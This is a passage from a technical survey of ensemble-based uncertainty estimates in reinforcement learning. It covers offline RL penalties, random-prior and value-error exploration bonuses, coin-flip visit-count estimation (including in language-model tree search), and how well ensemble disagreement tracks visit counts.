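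This rule always pulls the values downwards as long as the heads disagree. The floor, the influence of the real data on nearby actions, and a schedule that reduces β_ood during training stop them from falling indefinitely. Training every unseen action towards 0 instead made the agent too pessimistic. Penalising only the targets from the data was not enough, and neither weight penalties nor pessimistic starting values could replace the sampled actions.

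PBRL's use of sampled actions has a partial theoretical justification. In a linear model, the sampled actions add terms to the matrix Λ and so replace λI, which supplies the prior in directions without data. The theorem requires the correct TD target for each sampled action, which an offline dataset lacks, so PBRL uses its own estimate minus the penalty.

PBRL averaged 74.4 on 15 locomotion datasets, against 67.6 for the best of the five earlier methods it was compared with. Adding a fixed random prior function to each head raised the average to 76.7 and cut the typical variation between seeds from 5.3 to 2.4. The priors complement action sampling because they increase the disagreement that sampling relies on.

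EDAC, an ensemble method that An and colleagues published in 2021, makes the heads disagree by training them to have different slopes. It builds on SAC-N, which trains N heads towards a shared target containing the lowest head's value. As Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, EDAC adds a loss equal to the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of heads:

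Σ_{i<j} cos( ∇ₐQᵢ(s,a), ∇ₐQⱼ(s,a) )

The gradient ∇ₐQ gives the direction in which a small change in the action raises the value fastest. Suppose all the heads agree on the value of an action a from the data. For a nearby action a + δ, head i predicts about Qᵢ(s,a) + δ·∇ₐQᵢ(s,a). If all the gradients are the same, the heads also agree on the value of a + δ, and the policy can move away from the data without any penalty. If the action has two components and the gradients of ten heads have length 1 and point in evenly spaced directions, the spread of their predictions at a + δ is 0.71 times the length of δ, whatever the direction of δ, so the penalty grows as the policy moves away from the data.

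The loss reduces the number of heads that SAC-N needs, but it also changes the meaning of the spread. The loss pushes the slopes apart at every action in the dataset, however often the action appears. How fast the spread grows away from the data therefore depends partly on the weight the designer gives this loss.

Yu and colleagues train their agent, DRVF, to increase the spread of its value estimates directly. DRVF keeps a probability distribution over the last layer of each network, samples several values from it, and adds a loss term that favours a high standard deviation among those values at actions drawn from the policy. This lets it work with two to five networks instead of the 10 to 50 that they attribute to SAC-N and PBRL. The policy may also choose actions that the data cover well, where the added loss increases the spread while training on the data reduces it.

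In Yu and colleagues' comparison on the same 15 datasets, DRVF averaged 83.9, EDAC 82.9, SAC-N 82.5 and PBRL with priors 76.7. The top three methods all use shared targets, so shared targets clearly don't prevent high scores on these tasks. Small differences between the methods mean little, because published scores vary with the implementation. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists a ten-head EDAC at 71.2 on these 15 datasets. On one hopper dataset, SAC-N scores 100.3 in Yu and colleagues' table and 40.8 in *UNIQ*.

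### How large should the penalty be?

A method that uses the lowest head has no explicit weight β, but the number of heads plays the same role. If the heads' values are normally distributed, the lowest of K lies on average about this many standard deviations below the mean:

Φ⁻¹( (K − π/8) / (K − π/4 + 1) )

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. That is 1.1 for 4 heads, 1.6 for 10 and 2.3 for 50. Adding heads to such an ensemble makes the spread more accurate and the agent more pessimistic at the same time. Reaching MSG's weight of 4 in this way would take about 19,000 heads.

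*UNIQ* aims to make the spread comparable across tasks. Its heads estimate the values of states instead of actions, which avoids evaluating untried actions. The method divides the spread by q̂, the 90th percentile of the absolute TD errors on a held-out 20 percent of the dataset. If q̂ is 0.25, a spread of 0.5 becomes 2, and the agent treats the state as poorly covered. If q̂ is 2, the same spread becomes 0.25, and the agent treats its estimate as reliable. The scaled spread determines how optimistic the learned value of the state is.

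This technique, split conformal calibration, guarantees that at least 90 percent of new transitions from the same data will have errors below q̂, but it guarantees nothing about the spread. Since q̂ is one number for the whole task, dividing by it cannot correct differences in scale between states. TD errors also include randomness in the rewards, so a noisy task has a large q̂ even with plentiful data.

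*UNIQ* also subtracts the spread from its training targets, but there it uses the raw spread and a weight chosen by hand, which was 0 on two datasets and 0.5 on the other seven. Its average score over the nine was 85.2, against 81.6 for IQL and 92.9 for EDAC. An ablation with one seed gives no evidence that calibration helped. On one hopper dataset, the agent scored 59.3 with calibration and 16.1 without it, but the calibrated run used a weight of 0 and the uncalibrated run a weight of 1. With a weight of 1, the calibrated agent scored 13.7.

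Chenreddy and Delage propose ERSAC, an agent that evaluates a policy using the plausible list of action values that is worst for the policy as a whole. The plausible lists for a state form a region called an uncertainty set. SAC-N instead takes the minimum for each action separately, which can combine the lowest estimates of heads that contradict each other. Suppose one head gives two actions the values 1 and 0, another gives them 0 and 1, and the policy picks each action half the time. Both heads value the policy at 0.5, but SAC-N values it at 0 because the minimum for each action is 0. ERSAC values it at 0.5 if the uncertainty set consists of all weighted averages of the heads. If the set is a box that covers each action's range separately, ERSAC reduces to SAC-N.

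A third choice is an ellipsoid fitted to the mean and covariance of the heads and large enough to cover 90 percent of them. The shape mattered most when data were scarce. In a small river-swimming task with ten transitions per state, the box scored 47 and the ellipsoid 60, but both scored about 100 with a thousand transitions per state. In a simulated lunar landing with 1,000 transitions, the box scored 69 and the ellipsoid 97.

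A large dataset can miss parts of a task just as a small one can. In one of Chenreddy and Delage's tasks, a machine wears out over ten states and its operator decides when to replace it. An operator trained to avoid risk replaces it from the sixth state on, so the data contain few visits to later states, however long the operator runs it. An operator that seeks risk waits until the ninth. Chenreddy and Delage control which parts of the task the data miss by varying the operator's attitude to risk when they generate their datasets.

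### Cheaper ensembles

Sixty-four separate networks are expensive. On one graphics processor, MSG with 64 heads trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single network. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three substitutes that save memory by sharing weights:

- Multi-head networks share everything except the last layer.
- MIMO (multi-input, multi-output) networks share everything except the input and output layers.
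- Batch Ensembles share one weight matrix per layer, which each head rescales with its own two vectors.

Batch Ensembles did best of the three on the locomotion tasks. In the mazes, all three failed at most settings, with both 4 and 64 heads. Shared weights probably make the heads generalise in the same way, as a shared trunk does, but the experiments don't show that this caused the failures.

The rank-one network uses the same construction as Batch Ensembles. For head k, each layer has the weights

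Wₖ = W ∘ (vₖsₖᵀ)

where W is common to all heads, vₖ and sₖ are the head's own vectors, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each head adds only 512. Ten heads need about 71,000 weights, against 655,000 for ten separate layers. Training took 17.8 seconds per thousand steps, compared with 103 for PBRL, and the average score on the 15 locomotion datasets was 83.6. The work dates from 2024, although the current version is from 2026. It reports returns on the three locomotion robots, where Batch Ensembles had also done reasonably well, so it does not answer the failure in the mazes.

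Chenreddy and Delage save computation by replacing the heads with an epinet, a small addition to one network that takes a random vector as an extra input. Each random vector acts as a different head, and a fixed random part serves as the prior function. In the lunar landing task with 1,000 transitions, the epinet and the ellipsoid built from an ensemble both scored 97.

### Comparing the spread with the data

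Only some of these methods come with a direct check of whether the spread is large where data are missing:

| Method | Next-state value in the targets | Evidence about the spread |
|---|---|---|
| MSG | Each head's own | Plot of a line with a gap in the data |
| PBRL | Each head's own, minus a common penalty | Five kinds of action in a walking task |
| DRVF | Shared minimum | Map of familiar and expert data |
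| *UNIQ* | Shared mean minus spread | Returns only |
| ERSAC | Shared worst case in a set | Returns by dataset size |
| Rank-one network | Shared minimum | One-dimensional regression; returns on robots |

Bai and colleagues measured PBRL's spread on a walking robot, keeping the states the same and varying the actions. The spread was smallest for the actions in the data, slightly larger when a little random noise was added to them, and much larger with a lot of noise or with completely random actions. The policy's own actions had values close to those of the actions in the data, which suggests that the penalty had kept the policy from drifting towards uncertain actions. PBRL therefore passes the ranking test when distance from the data stands in for the visit count.

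Yu and colleagues judged PBRL less favourably. They trained on a dataset of mediocre behaviour and compared the spread there with the spread on expert data, whose states and actions the agent had not seen. After compressing both datasets into a two-dimensional map, they found that DRVF's spread was higher on the expert data and that PBRL's did not reliably separate the two. This is weak evidence because it comes from the developers of a competing method, and such compression distorts distances. The result is still compatible with Bai and colleagues' check, which did not include unfamiliar states. PBRL never trains on such states, because it samples untried actions only in states from the dataset.

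## Neural agents since 2025: testing disagreement against where the agent has been

PBRL's developers checked its spread without counting visits. Diaz-Bone and colleagues came closer to a count by estimating how densely an agent had visited each region of a continuous task, then checking whether its value heads disagreed more where visits were sparse. After ordinary training, the spread was about the same in sparsely and densely visited regions. They identify three failures behind results like this one and combine a remedy for each in an agent called DEVOTE.

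### A density estimate in place of a count

Diaz-Bone and colleagues started with a partly trained policy that swings a pole upright on a moving cart. They froze the policy and trained only the value networks for two million steps. If an agent explores using the ensemble's disagreement, that disagreement also determines where the agent goes, which creates a correlation between disagreement and visit counts. *DORA The Explorer* (2018) takes the same precaution when it compares a learned counter with true visit counts, by choosing actions without the counter.

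They then fixed 120 test states, made up of six configurations of the cart and pole at 20 rotation speeds each. To estimate how often the policy had been near each test state, they used a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each of 30,000 visited states. They labeled the densest third of the test states familiar and the thinnest third unfamiliar, and dropped the middle third. They scored the spread by its AUC for separating unfamiliar states from familiar ones, and by its correlation with the error of the value estimate, measured against the average return of 16 runs of the policy.

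These labels are a rough substitute for counts. The density covers states but ignores actions, and it becomes blurred in high dimensions. One test uses a simulated cheetah whose state has 17 coordinates, and the standard rule gives a kernel width of about 0.57 standard deviations in each. Leaving out the middle third also makes the ranking test easier.

### Agreement between clusters of data

Each head in this study is the sum of a trainable network and a fixed random prior, like the heads that solved Deep Sea. To isolate the effect of the prior, Diaz-Bone and colleagues first tested it on ordinary regression, which has no next states, with training points in three clusters on a line. Between the clusters, the heads agreed closely but were wrong, both in a plain bootstrapped ensemble and in one with the usual random-network priors. The random networks were almost straight lines over this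 range, so fitting the data cancelled them between the clusters too.

Their replacement is a sum of m = 1,024 random cosine waves:

g(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ cos(ωⱼᵀx + bⱼ)

The frequencies ωⱼ and phases bⱼ are random and differ from head to head. The designer chooses a length scale ℓ, and the prior's values at two inputs a distance r apart have correlation exp(−r²/2ℓ²). With ℓ = 1, a single data point can at best reduce the spread to 10 percent of its initial value at a distance of 0.1 and to 80 percent at a distance of 1. At a distance of 2 it has almost no effect. The length scale therefore determines how much a visit to one state also counts as a visit to nearby states.

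The comparison used ensembles of ten on eight standard regression datasets, with the middle third of each dataset held out along one input. The AUC in this table measures how well the ensemble's spread separated familiar points from held-out points with large errors.

| Ensemble | AUC for unfamiliar points | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, no priors | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Random-network priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
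| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, ℓ = 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were best at identifying unfamiliar points, and the bootstrapped ensemble was best at predicting the size of its own errors. This is probably because Diaz-Bone and colleagues trained the priors on the inputs alone, so the priors' spread cannot reflect how noisy or hard to fit the labels are, whereas the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble can. The figure of 0.844 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best score among several length scales tested on the same data, and the same setting reached only 0.603 on one dataset.

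### Priors that leak into the targets

With TD backups, the priors cause a new problem. Each head's value is f + g, where f is the trainable part. Substituting this into the TD backup shows that f learns as if its reward were

r + γg(s′,a′) − g(s,a)

Suppose a head's prior is 0.4 at the current state-action pair and −0.3 at the next one, with γ = 0.9 and no reward. Its trainable part is then trained as if the reward were 0.9 × (−0.3) − 0.4 = −0.67. These extra terms cancel along a path, so they do no lasting harm when values are stored in a table. A network has to fit them along with the real reward, using targets that keep changing. In the cheetah task, this led to large overestimates when the length scale was small.

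DEVOTE uses three networks. The base network, which all heads share, learns ordinary Q-values from the rewards. The corrector learns −g, which cancels the prior g at visited pairs. The residual network learns γ times whatever remains at the next pair, which carries it back to earlier states. If the corrector has cancelled the prior everywhere except at one untried action, where 0.5 is left, then with γ = 0.9 the residual network learns 0.45 one step earlier and 0.405 two steps earlier. The uncertainty Bellman equation passes variances back in a similar way, but in DEVOTE each head passes back its own signed remainder.

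On the cart and pole, this change improved both scores at all five length scales. The spread became small in densely visited regions and stayed large outside them. On the cheetah, the change helped only when ℓ was 2.5 or more. The results come from three seeds and appear only as plots, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

DEVOTE's spread tracks familiarity better than the spread it replaces, but nothing in its design makes the spread fall like 1/√n. The corrector's target at a given pair is the same on every visit, so with enough training a single visit can cancel the prior there. DEVOTE has eight heads and a listed bootstrap probability of 0.5. If that means each head trains on half the data, the masks can only delay when a head first trains on a transition, as they do when rewards are deterministic.

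For exploration, DEVOTE carries back the absolute value of the remainder, |g + c|. The remainders then add up along a path instead of partly cancelling, which should exaggerate uncertainty over long horizons, as summed bonuses do, but Diaz-Bone and colleagues found this version more stable and more effective than the signed one. |g + c| measures how badly each corrector predicts its own prior, not how much the heads disagree. RND's bonus is the square of the same quantity, with a single prior.

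### Networks that stop adapting

A good local signal helps only if the agent follows it. As the agent explores, the corrector cancels the prior in one region after another, so the exploration target keeps moving. Networks trained for a long time on moving targets can lose the ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. One symptom is dormant neurons, which Diaz-Bone and colleagues define as units whose average activation is at most 5 percent of the average for their layer.

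They let agents explore a U-shaped maze without rewards for four million steps. Every 50,000 steps, they moved the weights of the residual network and the exploration policy part of the way towards fresh random values:

θ ← (1 − λ)θ + λθ₀

They tried λ between 0 and 0.75, with five seeds for each value. Agents with stronger resets covered more of the maze. Without resets, the share of dormant neurons grew and the agent stalled. In one pair of runs, the agent with λ = 0.5 had entered the far corridor by step 500,000, while the agent without resets was still in the part it already knew. Dormant neurons are only part of the explanation, since a moderate reset removed almost all of them and the agent still explored too little.

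Diaz-Bone and colleagues compared the full DEVOTE agent with four others in three tasks without rewards, scored by coverage, the share of state bins that an agent visits at least once. One of the four was an ensemble with random-network priors that trained on bootstrapped data and followed one head per episode. It did well in a spiral maze but gained little coverage in a 50-row Deep Sea or on the cheetah. DEVOTE had the best coverage in the maze and on the cheetah, and matched the best of the other agents in Deep Sea. Its length scale was chosen separately for each task after a preliminary sweep, which favours DEVOTE in the continuous tasks. In Deep Sea the length scale made almost no difference, because each cell has its own input and nearly any random prior can mark it as new.

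### Random value functions with matching rewards

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, give up the spread of value heads altogether. Their method, VBE, keeps a single set of ordinary Q-values and adds a separate bonus. It draws k random functions fᵢ and invents a reward for each:

Rᵢ = fᵢ(s,a) − γfᵢ(s′,a′)

A second network f̂ᵢ then learns the value function for this reward by TD backups. The correct answer is fᵢ itself, because in the sum of discounted rewards every term after the first cancels. The bonus is the largest remaining error:

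b(s,a) = maxᵢ | f̂ᵢ(s,a) − fᵢ(s,a) |

The agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + c·b(s,a), where b is the bonus and c is its weight. If f̂ᵢ is wrong at the next state, the error passes back through the target, so a familiar state that leads to unfamiliar ones keeps its bonus.

VBE is closely related to ensembles with random priors. Its invented reward is, apart from sign and scale, the same term that leaks into the targets in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' analysis. For a fixed policy, the part of each head's prior that training has not yet cancelled is therefore the same kind of error as VBE's. However, a prior scale of 10 multiplies the variance of this term in the heads' targets by 100, whereas VBE applies its scale c only when it chooses an action.

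A reward bonus reaches the Q-values only after the agent has received it, so it does little to encourage trying an action for the first time. VBE's errors, by contrast, are large before any visit. Wahab and colleagues prove that if c is large enough, a given action's starting value exceeds any chosen level with high probability. For 64 features, 20 random functions and a level of 1, their formula gives c ≈ 5.6 at 95 percent probability. With fewer than eight functions, the formula gives no guarantee at that probability.

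The error tracks coverage better than it tracks visit counts. Once f̂ᵢ is correct at every next state the agent has seen, the target equals fᵢ(s,a) exactly, whichever next state occurs. Reward noise and random transitions therefore cannot keep the error above zero, and there is no noise to average out over many visits. The speed of the decline depends on training. VBE updates one randomly chosen predictor per step, so adding predictors slows the decline.

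Wahab and colleagues compared VBE with Bootstrapped DQN with random priors on Deep Sea grids without rewards, using five runs of 10,000 episodes each. VBE visited every state at every grid size, even with a single random function. Bootstrapped DQN did so on grids with 30 and 35 rows but not on larger ones. On the 50-row grid, which has 1,275 reachable states, all the methods quickly reached about 300, but only VBE kept finding new ones at a steady rate until it had visited them all. A version that learned each fᵢ by plain regression, without TD backups, explored less, probably because its errors disappeared too fast.

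VBE also learned faster and reached higher final performance on four small control tasks, and it beat Bootstrapped DQN on all six Atari games in the comparison. The Atari result, from three runs of 25 million steps, is weaker evidence about the bonus. RND performed about as well as VBE in several games, and each Bootstrapped DQN head controls only a tenth of the episodes, a handicap that VBE avoids.

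### An error equal to the variance of an ensemble

In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) arrive at the same invented reward in a different way and prove what the resulting error means. Their method, UVU, trains a network u on the reward from one fixed random network g. The networks also take a description of the policy or task as input, so one model can estimate the uncertainty of many policies.

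For very wide networks that train to convergence, the theorem states

E[ ½(u − g)² ] = Var[Q]

where the variance is over the starting weights of an ensemble of ordinary Q-networks. The factor ½ has a simple origin. Training removes from u − g whatever the data determine, just as it does for the difference between two ensemble members, and the difference of two independent members has twice the variance of one. Zanger and colleagues also prove that the average error over M output heads has exactly the same distribution as the variance computed from M + 1 separate Q-networks.

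Suppose the data for a chain of states contain only action a, but the policy under evaluation takes action b in the third state. For that untried action, g gives the value 1.0 and u starts at 0.4. With γ = 0.7, u's final error is 0.6 in the third state, 0.42 in the second and 0.29 in the first, however often the data cover the first two states. If the policy always takes action a, u recovers g completely.

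The members of the theorem's ensemble all train on all the data and differ only in their starting weights. Neither the rewards nor any added noise affects the ensemble's variance, so recording the same transition a thousand times would give the same variance as recording it once. UVU therefore has the same weakness as linear heads at p = 1.

Zanger and colleagues tested UVU offline on GoToDoor, a grid world in which an agent must open a door of a given colour. The demonstrator is expert but fails systematically on some tasks, such as doors in the north wall. Before each episode the agent may reject the tasks it is least sure of. Most combinations of task and grid appear in the data, so familiarity with the starting state does not reveal which tasks to reject. These are the average returns:

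| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 8 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 4.06 | 3.39 |
| RND | 3.94 | 2.53 | 2.25 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors, 3 heads | 8.69 | 5.91 | 4.64 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors, 15 heads | 10.50 | 7.68 | 6.09 |
| Bootstrapped DQN with priors, 35 heads | 10.58 | 7.92 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 8.03 | 6.72 |

UVU, using one model, matched the 35-head ensemble on the smaller grids and scored slightly higher on the larger ones. RND, whose signal is purely local, did worse than rejecting tasks at random. An RND variant with an added uncertainty prior did much better, scoring 5.64 on the largest grid, but still trailed the large ensembles. This is good evidence that a value's uncertainty depends on what the agent may encounter later, not on visits to the current state.

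### Ensemble variance as a regression problem

A second method from the same group, which Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025) call contextual similarity distillation, or CSD, computes the variance of an ensemble with one model and without any random reward. For a wide network, a function Θ(x,x′) measures how much training at one input changes the output at another. If X is the set of training inputs, an infinite ensemble of such networks with suitable priors has the variance

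Θ(x,x) − Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹ Θ(X,x)

Computing the second term directly requires inverting a matrix as large as the dataset, but the term is also what a network outputs at x after training on the labels Θ(X,x), the similarities between each data point and x. Suppose there is one data point, its similarity to x is 0.8, and all self-similarities equal 1. The network trains towards 0.8 at the data point and generalises to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 at x, so the variance is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Because the labels depend on x, CSD gives the network x as a second input and trains it on many values of x at once.

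The formula is the limit of λ times the squared elliptical bonus as λ goes to zero. In a table, that quantity is λ/(n+λ) for a state-action pair visited n times, which tends to 1 if the pair is unvisited and to 0 otherwise. So CSD's idealised variance again depends on where the data are, not on how much there is. It also applies to an ensemble that fits fixed labels, so an agent needs TD backups to pass it to earlier states.

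CSD distinguished familiar from unfamiliar image datasets with an average AUC of 0.966, against 0.940 for an ensemble of 15 and 0.923 for an ensemble of three. In the video game VizDoom, agents had to find a distant goal in a maze, with no reward until they reached it. Only the agent with CSD's bonus found the goal every time across ten seeds and three starting distances. RND came closest, ahead of bootstrapped DQN with priors. This is a strong result for exploration, but it cannot show whether the bonus ranks visited places by count.

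### Learning the count itself

None of these errors has a reason to fall like 1/√n, because their targets contain no noise. A coin-flip network adds the noise on purpose. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, describe the method, which Lobel and colleagues introduced in 2023. At every visit to a state, the agent flips d coins, records each as +1 or −1, and trains a network to predict the result from the state. The flips are unpredictable, so the best the network can do is output the average of the flips it has seen there. After n visits, that average satisfies

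E[ (1/d) ‖f(s)‖² ] = 1/n

If the flips over four visits are +1, −1, +1 and +1, they average 0.5, and the square of that average is ¼, which happens to equal 1/n exactly. The estimate from a single coin is usually far off. With 20 coins, the estimate of 1/√n is typically off by about 16 percent.

Each of the d outputs acts as an ensemble head estimating the value of an action with true value 0 and noise of standard deviation 1. The single-action formula σ/√n applies with σ = 1 everywhere, so the estimate passes the rate and scale tests in a table. However, it does not depend on the real rewards, and it is unreliable at n = 0. A network with small starting weights and no training on nearby states outputs almost 0 for a new state, as it would for a state with a very high count.

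*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) generalises the idea to random targets with any mean μ(s) and variance σ²(s). It proves that ‖f(s) − μ(s)‖²/σ²(s) is an unbiased estimate of 1/n, with lower variance than the estimate from a similar earlier method.

Researchers have begun to estimate visit counts with coin flips when training language models, where exact counts are useless because a text almost never repeats. *Count Counts* (2025) bases an exploration reward on these estimates. Zhang and colleagues use them in tree search, in which a model extends a tree of partial answers and branches with few visits get a bonus. In one of their search trees, two branches follow the same algebraic derivation in different words, but the first has eight visits and the second has one, so ordinary counting treats the second as unexplored. They prove for a bandit that when every inferior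 strategy has m equivalent wordings, counting each wording separately leads to m times as much regret in the long run as counting them together.

Their fix attaches a coin-flip network to the language model's internal representations and uses the learned count in the bonus. On five mathematics competitions, average accuracy rose from 27.8 to 32.8 percent for one model and from 62.1 to 66.5 percent for another. Replacing only the counts at test time, with the same trained model, gave gains of 3.8 and 2.7 points. But the coin-flip network is frozen during testing, so the learned counts reflect what was familiar in training and do not change as the search proceeds. Sharing between branches is also modest. Sixteen training updates on one branch raised the counts of branches with the same reasoning by 5.5 percent and lowered those of branches with different reasoning by 3.2 percent.

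*CDE* (2025) uses disagreement for the same purpose. It places several value heads on one language model, trains each on a random fraction of the sampled answers, and adds the standard deviation of the heads' predictions to the reward. If each batch of answers is used only once, a head never trains on the answers outside its fraction, so this is subsampling in the statistical sense and the single-action formula should roughly apply. Zhang and colleagues' main experiments do not include *CDE*, so it remains unclear whether disagreement or a learned count works better for language models.

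### Maps of the spread beside true counts

In a grid world, unlike in a continuous task, the experimenter can record every visit and compare ensemble disagreement with the counts. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closest to a direct test. Its ensemble members predict whole distributions of returns, and disagreement is the average distance between pairs of those distributions. The paper maps this disagreement in Deep Sea beside 1/(n + 0.1), where n is the visit count, at several points in training. Each cell shows the larger of its two actions' values. The two maps change in similar ways as the agent explores.

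In that paper's theory, disagreement tracks local counts because it estimates only the error of a single TD backup at a cell, which visits there should reduce. A separate learned bonus carries uncertainty back from later states, so it should stay high at the starting cell until the agent has explored the whole grid, even though that cell has the most visits.

Both this comparison and van der Vaart's maps of a Q-network ensemble have to be judged by eye. No published study of neural value heads seems to plot each cell's spread against its visit count on log axes, as the rate test requires, although the data behind such maps would be enough. Tests of pseudo-counts have gone further. *Efficient Anti-exploration via VQVAE and Fuzzy Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded 10,000 random steps in each of four grid worlds and reports that its pseudo-counts matched the true counts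 exactly.

Some evidence suggests that disagreement about values is a poor measure of familiarity. When *Query The Agent* (2022) replaced disagreement about the next state with disagreement about Q-values in a set of mazes, performance became much worse. The paper's explanation is that Q-values are noisier than predictions of the next state. However, predictions of the next state also have a weakness.

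### Familiar inputs, changed physics

Khan and Šiljak studied a robot model that predicts how a block moves when a pusher touches it, so their results concern dynamics, not values. On the slippery floor, disagreement fell while the error rose. They also tested a sudden shove that moved the block by 80 pixels. The physical error rose elevenfold, but disagreement did not change at first. Two steps later, with the displaced block visible, disagreement was 26 percent lower than without the shove. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13 percent, the largest increase in that set of tests. Used as an alarm with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, disagreement flagged 2 percent of the runs on the slippery floor.

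The images contained evidence of the slippery floor, since a simple classifier could tell slippery runs from normal ones with an AUC of 0.77, but the predictors had learned not to use it. When Khan and Šiljak replaced the earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removes all motion, the error on the slippery floor changed by less than 3 percent. The training data had only one level of friction, and the block moved only when the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. All three predictors had the same gap, so Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help.

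In this case disagreement behaved much as a visit count would, and a count would also have missed the change. The positions and actions were as familiar on the slippery floor as before, and only their consequences were new. The evidence comes from one task and three predictors trained for about 5 percent as many steps as the original model, although the original model ignored motion in the same way. The gap between the predicted and observed next frame did respond, doubling on the slippery floor, but a robot can compute it only after it has acted.
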